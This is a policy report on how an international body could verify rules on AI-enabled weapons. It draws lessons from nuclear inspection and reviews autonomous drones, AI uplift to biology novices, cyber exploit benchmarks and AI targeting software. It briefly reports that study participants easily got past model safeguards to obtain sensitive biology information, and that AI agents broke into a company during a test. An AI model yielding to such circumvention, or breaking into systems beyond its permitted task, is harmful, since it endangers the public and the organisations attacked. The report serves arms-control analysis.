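# Detecting and verifying AI-enabled weapons and large-scale disinformation: what an international body would need

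## Detection, verification and attribution

Several international organisations check whether states keep their promises about weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. No organisation has the mandate or the means to do this for weapons that depend on AI, or for large disinformation campaigns. What staff, legal powers, data and money would such an organisation need, and how far could anyone trust its findings?

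An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a means of making or using one, in which an AI system does a task that matters to the harm. Examples include a drone that picks its own targets and software that helps someone design a pathogen. A disinformation campaign is an organised effort to deceive a public using false content, false identities or both. These activities leave very different traces, so a single method of checking is unlikely to work for all of them. An international body might be able to check some in advance, detect others only after the event, and hardly check the rest at all.

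### From a suspicion to a finding

Detection is noticing signs that an activity may be taking place. Verification is establishing, by agreed means, whether a party is keeping a stated obligation. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) described it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party complies. Where no treaty forbids an activity, outsiders can still detect it, but there is no compliance to verify. This is largely the case today for military AI and disinformation.

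Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act. In nuclear inspection this often takes little work, because a reactor stands on some state's territory, but with a cyberattack or a network of fake accounts it can be the main difficulty. Someone must then judge compliance. The UN panel wrote that an international body may do the verifying, but the states party to the treaty are ultimately responsible for that judgment. EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation institutes, treats enforcement, meaning the measures that bring a violator back into compliance, as a separate step.

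Suppose a satellite photographs a large new building in a desert, and the building appears in no declaration. A declaration is a party's own account of its relevant sites, systems or activities, which inspectors then check. The photograph is a detection, but a weak one, because many large buildings have harmless uses. A case from Syria shows how long the steps after detection can take.

In September 2007 Israel bombed an unfinished building in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, which it later said was a nuclear reactor. Syria had not declared a reactor there. According to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, Syria refused access when the IAEA first asked for it in 2008, and later cleared the site. Fayez and Dincel (2026), in *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*, mention an agency visit in 2008, so the refusal cannot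 have covered the whole year. Inspectors relied on indirect evidence instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that blocks radiation. Syria told inspectors that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and the buyers stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

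By 2011 the IAEA thought it "very likely" that Syria had been building a reactor, and its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, found Syria in non-compliance. Proving it took another fifteen years. In 2024 inspectors collected samples near the site that contained human-made uranium particles, as Arms Control Today (2025) reported. The government then fell, and in August 2026 its successor let inspectors in. The IAEA could then establish that the old authorities had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

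Even so, the finding does not settle whether the programme was military or who helped with it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the reactor had lacked only its fuel and was of a type well suited to making weapons material. But he avoided calling the programme clearly military, as the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026) reported. US intelligence concluded long ago that North Korea helped to build the reactor. Grossi said he had no mandate to look into that, and left the next steps to the Board. Verification therefore succeeded nineteen years after the bombing, thanks to a change of government, but the attribution of outside help still rests on one state's intelligence.

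### How treaty verification works

Verification usually starts with a declaration. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons tell the IAEA what nuclear material they hold, how much, and where. A state can still lie, but it has to lie in detail, which makes the lie easier to catch. An inspector may need only one visit to disprove the figure for a single building, but would have to see nearly everything to disprove a national total.

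Inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is correct and complete, and the IAEA (2013) describes doing both as its right and its obligation. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

Inspectors check correctness mostly by accounting for material. They count containers, weigh them and measure their radiation, and they put seals and cameras on material that nobody should touch between visits. Baker explains how the IAEA guards against two ways of stealing from a store. Inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many cans to catch somebody who empties a few, and they measure a random sample very precisely to catch somebody who skims a little from a lot of cans. The agency chooses a sample size that gives it a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

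The reason not to aim for 99% is that each added percentage point of certainty requires more extra measurements than the one before. As an invented example, suppose a thief has skimmed from one can in twenty in a very large store, and that the precise measurement never errs. A random sample of *n* cans then misses the theft with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. A 90% chance of catching it takes 45 cans, 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 90.

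Verifying that a declaration is complete is much harder, because inspectors have no list of secret sites. They can look for inconsistencies in what the state did declare, such as nuclear waste that contains less plutonium than it should. But according to Baker, they depend mostly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which provide them voluntarily and unevenly. He finds no independent IAEA process for locating hidden sites that compares with its routine at declared ones. Inspectors still need to follow up a tip, even when the intelligence agency already knows the answer, because an agency with secret methods and a national interest will convince few other governments by itself.

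Inspectors then visit declared plants routinely, either on a schedule or at random times. Inspections elsewhere depend on the agreement. A state that has signed an Additional Protocol, the stronger set of inspection rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1990s, must open a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory to be tested for uranium.

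Once the evidence is collected, someone has to judge what it shows. The IAEA can raise the alarm when it cannot confirm a state's compliance, without proving that the state is making a bomb. In practice, Baker writes, it seems to wait until the evidence of a serious breach is fairly clear. It also grades its conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, and vouched only for the declared material in 61. So even the best-equipped inspectorate in the field has not concluded that declarations are complete for nearly half of the states that have granted it the stronger powers. This is not an accusation against those states, and in many cases the agency's work is unfinished.

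### Looking in from outside, and asking to come in

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used to monitor other states without their help. They were the only formal method of verifying the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, the SALT I agreements of the 1970s, because Moscow rejected inspectors as spies. This worked fairly well because missile silos are large and hard to hide from satellites, but it also needed some cooperation. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's means or deliberately conceal things from them, but kept the right to block spying on matters outside the treaty. The line between prohibited concealment and permitted blocking was sensitive from the start.

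The body would have no satellites or spies unless states lent or paid for them. But an international organisation can own sensors. The network that monitors for nuclear explosions has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

A challenge inspection is one that a party or an inspectorate demands at short notice because it suspects a breach, often at an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections anywhere and at any time, and the state has no right to refuse. The IAEA's "special inspections" need the state's consent in practice, and even under an Additional Protocol a state may say it cannot give access to a particular location and offer a neighbouring one instead. For a challenge inspection to work, the UN panel said, a government must be willing to demand it, the location must be correct, and inspectors must arrive before the evidence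 is gone and get real access to rooms, papers and people. The panel noted that challenge inspections are an ordinary courtesy under some agreements and hardly ever used under others. Arriving in time looks especially hard for AI, because deleting a file takes minutes, far less time than Syria needed to clear a building site.

Verification systems have so many parts that they are hard to rank against one another. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), a short project on 31 arms control agreements, scores each agreement on six features, including the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. Users set the weight of each feature, which reflects the lack of an agreed measure.

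### Nitze's test

No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators needed a standard below perfection. They still cite the one set out by Paul Nitze, who led the US delegation when talks opened on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes him as calling verification effective if, when one side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", the other can detect the violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

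Nitze acknowledged in a December 1987 speech that the treaty could not rule out a Soviet missile hidden somewhere on Soviet territory. The speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Only inspections anywhere, at any time and without refusal would offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. Nitze argued that a few hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviets could not test them, train crews on them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. A newspaper cutting in the same file describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the declared Soviet total of 650 SS-20 missiles was complete, with one camp arguing that the treaty left room for a substantial covert force.

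The IAEA has in effect quantified both parts of the test. "Significant" means roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium. "In time" means inspecting every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could be made into a weapon. Critics say the amounts are too high and the intervals out of date, but no treaty sets any comparable figures for AI systems.

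Nitze's reasoning also depended on the fact that an army cannot rely on missiles without visible preparation. The same reasoning applies to AI-enabled weapons that need factories, test ranges and trained units. But there may be almost no warning if the violation is a software update to drones that a state already owns, or a disinformation campaign that takes effect in the last week before an election. Mittelsteadt points out that imperfect checks can still deter a cheat who is unsure of the odds of being caught. That is a smaller benefit than the one Nitze promised.

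### The record so far

Baker reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop new states from getting the bomb, those that limited American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. He finds that the strongest verification system in wide use for each kind has had no known major failure. For example, in about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards.

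The older IAEA system was not designed to find secret nuclear facilities, and it did so poorly. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built them while under ordinary safeguards, and routine inspections missed them. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. Baker reports that the negotiators of the original rules had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant and that most countries could not build one anyway; they also thought wide access for inspectors was politically impossible. The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War overturned these views. In 1995 the IAEA Board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that countries' declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a US Department of Energy timeline, and the Additional Protocol followed.

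The reformed system has rarely been tested. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while under an Additional Protocol. The one partial test is Iran, where inspectors used their wider powers to sample three suspect places and found processed uranium at all of them. Three successes are weak evidence, because a system that caught only half of all violators would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The record also contains only the cases that somebody eventually uncovered, although Baker reasonably argues that states which succeed in getting a bomb usually want others to know.

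Inspectors do well where a state has told them where to look. This limits how much the body could rely on inspections, because no state would declare most of the AI activities that worry people.

### False alarms

Baker concentrates on missed violations. False alarms matter as much to a body that has to accuse governments, and their share of all alarms rises quickly as violations become rarer. The figures below are illustrative.

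If 10 of 10,000 sites are violating an agreement, the base rate, meaning the share of real violations among all the cases examined, is one in a thousand. A screening method, such as software that analyses satellite images, might flag 90% of violators and wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites. It would then flag 9 of the 10 violators and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent sites. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

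If one case in ten were a violation, the same instrument would produce 900 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 91% of alarms would be real. An error rate therefore means little unless we know how common violations are, and nobody knows that for a secret activity.

A second check on the flagged sites removes nearly all the false alarms if it is independent of the first and equally good. It confirms 90% of the 9 real cases, about 8, and wrongly confirms 1% of the 100 false ones, about 1, so about 89% of the remaining alarms are real. Before any check, the odds that a given site is a violator are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times more likely at a guilty site than at an innocent one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 90, first to about 1 to 11 and then to about 8 to 1. However, the two checks together miss nearly two violators out of ten, while one check alone misses one.

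Two checks are independent if a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Two analysts who study the same blurred photograph are not independent, and neither are two intelligence agencies that rely on the same defector. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the share of alarms that are real rises only to about 14%. If it repeats every error, it adds no evidence and only makes people more confident than they should be.

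| Procedure | Violators flagged (of 10) | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Two independent checks | about 8 | about 1 | 89% |
| Second check repeats half of the false alarms | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| Second check repeats every error | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

This is why inspectorates screen cheaply first and then send people with a different kind of instrument. A laboratory analysing a cloth from inside a building is unlikely to repeat a satellite analyst's mistake about its roof. Activities that the body could screen from a distance but never follow up in person are a worry for the same reason. The 90% in the example is also probably too high for hidden sites, since the IAEA's own goal of 90 to 95% applies to material in places that states have declared.

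### What inspectors would be looking for

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer worked out from examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. It takes an input, such as a question or a frame of video, and calculates an output, such as a paragraph or the label "tank".

A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the files leaves the originals unchanged.

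Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this a vast number of times. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Engineers measure the total computation, or compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Running a model means using its trained weights to turn a new input into an output. Each run takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, and small models can run on a laptop or aboard a drone.

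Nuclear material is unusually easy to inspect because, as Baker notes, it is rare, it emits radiation, and making it is the hardest step in building a bomb. Model weights have none of these advantages, and the nearest equivalent is the large stock of chips that training requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear distinction between declared and undeclared activity to these chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that large computing centres are used as declared and that no undeclared uses or hidden centres exist. According to the paper, many of the tools for this have yet to be built or seriously tested. Weapons pose a more basic problem because AI software leaves no obvious outward mark, Mittelsteadt writes, so it is hard to tell whether a person or a program controls a given function of a drone.

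## Which AI-enabled weapons cause the most concern

Whether a person or a program controls a drone matters most for autonomous weapons, which are one class of AI-enabled weapon. Governments and researchers also worry about biological and chemical weapons developed with AI help, cyberattacks that AI plans or carries out, and AI that advises commanders, including those who control nuclear weapons. These dangers differ in how severe they could be, how many people could cause them, and what a rule could cover. The INF Treaty banned objects, in this case missiles of a certain range. A rule could also cover AI models, facilities such as laboratories, or acts such as attacks on hospitals. Inspectors can count objects and visit facilities, but they would find models and acts much harder to check.

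### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Turkish broadcaster A News points out that the pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every targeting decision, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

A remotely controlled drone needs a pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Software that recognises targets removes both needs, so a small force could launch far more drones than it has pilots. But whoever launches them may not know exactly what they will hit, or when and where.

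In Ukraine, both armies fly drones whose software stays locked on a target after the pilot has chosen it, so jamming in the last stretch of the flight no longer protects the target. This use is well documented, but because a human still chooses the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Claims of full autonomy are common but rarely confirmed. Even the best-known case, a drone in Libya in 2020, rests on a UN panel's account of what the drone's makers had programmed it to do. A News notes that public information often leaves the degree of human involvement in an attack unclear. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to exaggerate their drones' autonomy, while an army accused of unlawful killing has a reason to play it down.

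Access to AI-enabled weapons is already wide and growing. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. The worst case is mass killing by thousands of cheap drones that pick out people by their appearance, though the number of drones an attacker could build or buy would limit the harm.

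Banning specific hardware would not work well for autonomous weapons, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Whether a weapon meets either criterion depends on how its software works and how soldiers use it.

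### Biological and chemical weapons

A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small group that succeeded once could harm millions of people, while the harm from a chemical weapon depends on how much the attackers make and release. AI could help with either by explaining methods, planning the work and diagnosing failures. Most of the public evidence concerns biology, and the main dispute is whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from making these weapons.

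AI clearly helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while others had only the internet. Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

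Laboratory work gave a different result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading LLMs of the time, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. With no teaching in laboratory methods, they had to work out how to do a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

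The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of success.

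The results for single tasks are more informative, since more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, lists them:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
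| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from the 2025 models is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

LLMs helped people much less in the laboratory than on a computer. A popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another cause by comparing participants' conversations with LLMs against their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Only 29 of the 77 people with LLMs ended up with both the right materials and a workable method. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the correct materials, but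 many of them had requested wrong materials too. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so difficulty with the handiwork explains less of the failure than the original count suggested.

The LLMs had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find a bigger benefit. This is plausible, but better answers to old questions don't necessarily mean that more people would finish the work. The 29 may also have already been more capable than the rest.

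Manual skill could become less of a barrier. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

For newer models, the public evidence comes mostly from their developers, who publish test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, labels the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons CB-1, and the ability to help with new ones CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5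 the same rating. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more reassuring, but its evidence is thin. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices. That is hard to establish from a small comparison of two models in which one participant's score was an outlier and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

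The body would be checking states, whose weapons programmes employ experts, but the best available trial provides little evidence about experts. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that the trial addressed only whether AI could help novices do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. A trial of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers is therefore more relevant to the body than the 5.2% figure, but outsiders have less evidence to check it against.

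Treaties already ban the weapons themselves. A further rule could cover facilities, such as laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, or it could require AI developers to test their models and restrict the dangerous help those models provide. A rule on models would do little about a state that trains its own model or removes the safeguards from one whose weights it holds.

### Cyberattacks

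AI makes skilled cyberattackers faster and could give less skilled ones abilities they lack. An attacker typically has to find a flaw in software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to get in), and move through the victim's network without being stopped.

Developers can measure fairly easily how well a model writes exploits. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model, with the public safeguards off, on turning known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol. ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement because Astra achieved a perfect score. Models may also have seen old flaws during training, so OpenAI added two tests designed to avoid this.

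A full attack requires many such steps in a row. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders looking for intruders, so the result does not show that a model could take over a well-guarded network.

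In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. ExploitBench and ExploitGym do not establish the first ability, since they start from flaws that somebody has already found. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a frightening label can be good publicity. But the rating required stricter isolation and monitoring even for internal use, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply, which is a reason to take it seriously.

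Access is widening quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that Astra would go to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so for now the danger depends heavily on those safeguards and on who gets the unrestricted version. Attacks may also happen without anyone intending them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

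A severe cyberattack could shut down hospitals, power stations and water supplies, and people would die. But victims can usually repair their systems, and a cyberattack does not spread from person to person, so its worst case is probably less deadly than a pandemic's, unless the target is a military system that controls nuclear weapons. A rule could forbid certain acts, such as attacks on hospitals, or restrict access to the most capable models. There is little else to regulate, because attackers use ordinary computers.

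### AI that advises commanders

Armies use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and compare plans. This software doesn't fire weapons, but it can influence the decision to fire. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, says it could help commanders analyse a battlefield faster and assess whether an attack would cause disproportionate civilian harm. The same speed could also lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation, and opaque software makes it harder to investigate unlawful attacks.

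The use of AI to identify targets in wartime is better documented than the use of autonomous weapons, partly because an army loses less by admitting it. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped to identify targets for American air strikes in the Middle East that month, and that people checked its recommendations. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the report, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources.

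If the +972 account is right, a human approved every strike, but the approval meant very little. A rule requiring only human approval would therefore have permitted those strikes.

The stakes are highest in nuclear command. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. A modern system might make fewer errors, but the base-rate problem from the previous section is especially severe here. No nuclear-armed state has ever faced a nuclear attack, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who has seen an AI system get nearly everything else right may find it hard to doubt a false warning of attack. Faster analysis may also encourage leaders to decide sooner.

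Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few could cause this worst case, but almost any army can use AI to suggest targets. The natural rule would require a human to make the decision to launch. An outsider could hardly check compliance, because the software runs on secret networks and no state would let foreign inspectors watch its leaders rehearse a nuclear war.

### Why governments and experts rank these dangers differently

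The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross have concentrated on autonomous weapons, largely for legal and humanitarian reasons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. According to A News, the Red Cross argues that this is difficult with a weapon whose effects its users cannot predict or limit. The UN human rights office also asks who would be accountable. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument regulating these weapons.

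Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, have opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. One argument against new rules is that humanitarian law already covers the weapons. These powers also have the most use for autonomy, and a ban that nobody can verify would restrain the states that obey it but not rivals that ignore it.

Biosecurity researchers worry more about rare events with enormous consequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US policymakers, made AI one of its technology priorities in 2026. The commission argues in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that LLMs can already give meaningful technical guidance at every stage of engineering a pathogen. The laboratory trial suggests that such guidance helped novices only a little in 2025, but even a small increase in the chance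 of a pandemic is a large expected loss. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found that AI gave novices a fivefold improvement. A fivefold improvement is well above the range that Hong and colleagues considered plausible for the 2025 models.

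Many states in the global South side with the Red Cross. Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica in 2023 called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Global South states have little prospect of leading the field in such weapons, and richer countries have often first used new arms in poorer ones. Restricting powerful models is less attractive to these states, because AI is dual use (both civilian and military) and the same restrictions could keep them from medical and commercial benefits. States also disagree about what "military" means. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that in some countries the armed forces also do policing and border control, so a rule on military AI would cover much more there.

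These groups are partly answering different questions. Drones and targeting software come first if the question is which AI-enabled weapons are already affecting wars. Biological weapons and AI in nuclear command could kill the most people, though the evidence that AI has raised either risk is less direct. They are also among the hardest for the body to observe. The ratings below are judgements, and the severity ratings describe a worst case, not a likely one.

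| Class | Severity of the worst case | Breadth of access | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | High: mass killing, limited by the number of weapons | Wide: many armies, and increasingly armed groups | Medium: factories, tests and wreckage are visible, but human control is not |
| Biological and chemical weapons developed with AI help | Extreme for a contagious pathogen; high for chemicals, limited by the quantity | Medium: many people can use the models, but laboratory skill is scarcer | Low: a small weapons laboratory can look like any other; large chemical plants are easier to see |
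| Cyberattacks planned or carried out by AI | High: failure of essential services, mostly repairable | Wide and growing, with limits on the strongest models | Low beforehand; often high afterwards, except for who did it |
| AI that advises commanders | Extreme in nuclear command; high in ordinary targeting | Nine states in nuclear command; almost any army in targeting | Very low: software and decisions stay on secret networks |

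## Checking whether a human controlled an attack

The most widely discussed rule for autonomous weapons is that a human must choose the target of every attack. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, words it as a duty to keep each attack by an uncrewed weapon under the control of a responsible and accountable person. His rule would allow armed drones, which around 40 countries already own, and would forbid only letting the computer decide whom or what to attack. To check compliance, the body would have to settle which weapons the rule covers, then find out who made a decision that may have taken a second, on a battlefield, with no outsider present.

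### Which weapons count as autonomous

Most weapons either clearly choose their own targets or clearly do not, but some common ones are harder to place.

Many warships carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The American Phalanx finds them by radar, and in automatic mode it fires without waiting for approval, because the crew has only seconds. It plainly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, yet hardly anyone wants to ban it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes an exception for such weapons. They could fire by themselves, though never against people, if they defend a place or vehicle with people in it, a human supervises them, and the threat arrives too fast for a human decision.

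A landmine also attacks without further human intervention, and the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. But its pressure plate reacts to weight, and it is odd to say that the mine selects anything. Gubrud and Altmann call mines and heat-seeking missiles "automatic", and would list such weapons as exceptions in the treaty. They also suggest separating automatic from autonomous weapons by their complexity. That distinction would be hard to apply, since some sea mines compare a passing ship's sound with a stored pattern before they explode. A list is cruder but easier to apply, and exempting landmines would do little harm because other treaties already restrict them.

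The United States uses the term semi-autonomous for weapons like the lock-on drones in Ukraine, where a pilot picks the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The definition is harder to apply to groups. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles. Each munition could search for an armoured vehicle and attack it, so an operator might select a column of tanks without selecting which tanks in it would be hit.

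The chair of a group of government experts in Geneva addressed this problem in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In his reading, a specific group is one that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have named only a class of objects, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, it is an autonomous weapon. The same munition could apparently count as autonomous in one attack and not in another, depending on what its users knew when they launched it. An inspector could not determine what the users knew by examining the munition.

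Some piloted drones also have a setting that lets them choose targets on their own. The chair said that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its main function or original purpose, so such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon even while a pilot is flying it. Under Altmann's rule, the same drone is legal as long as a pilot chooses its targets. His rule suits an inspectorate better because inspectors may not be able to see a capability in software, but an attack leaves evidence.

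Neither version defines what a human has to do to "select" a target. Gubrud and Altmann complain that the US military's directive on autonomy doesn't make clear whether the operator must move a cursor on to the target or can just say "go" when the computer shows only one. They would require an unmistakable physical action, and a commander with enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Much current targeting software would not meet that second requirement.

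### What governments have agreed

The Geneva experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. After three years of talks, the experts adopted a non-binding text on the night of 4 September 2026.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text for governments the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text defines autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible. He did not mention any verification measures in his summary.

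Late changes weakened the text, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability is probably the most serious loss for the body, because it usually means that someone can reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, which an investigator would want first. The chair had also dropped a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" risked watering down duties that states already have.

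Governments also disagree about what they have accepted. Türkiye said the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use or oblige anyone to share source code. Russia said states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If every state does that, inspectors will have no common standard to apply.

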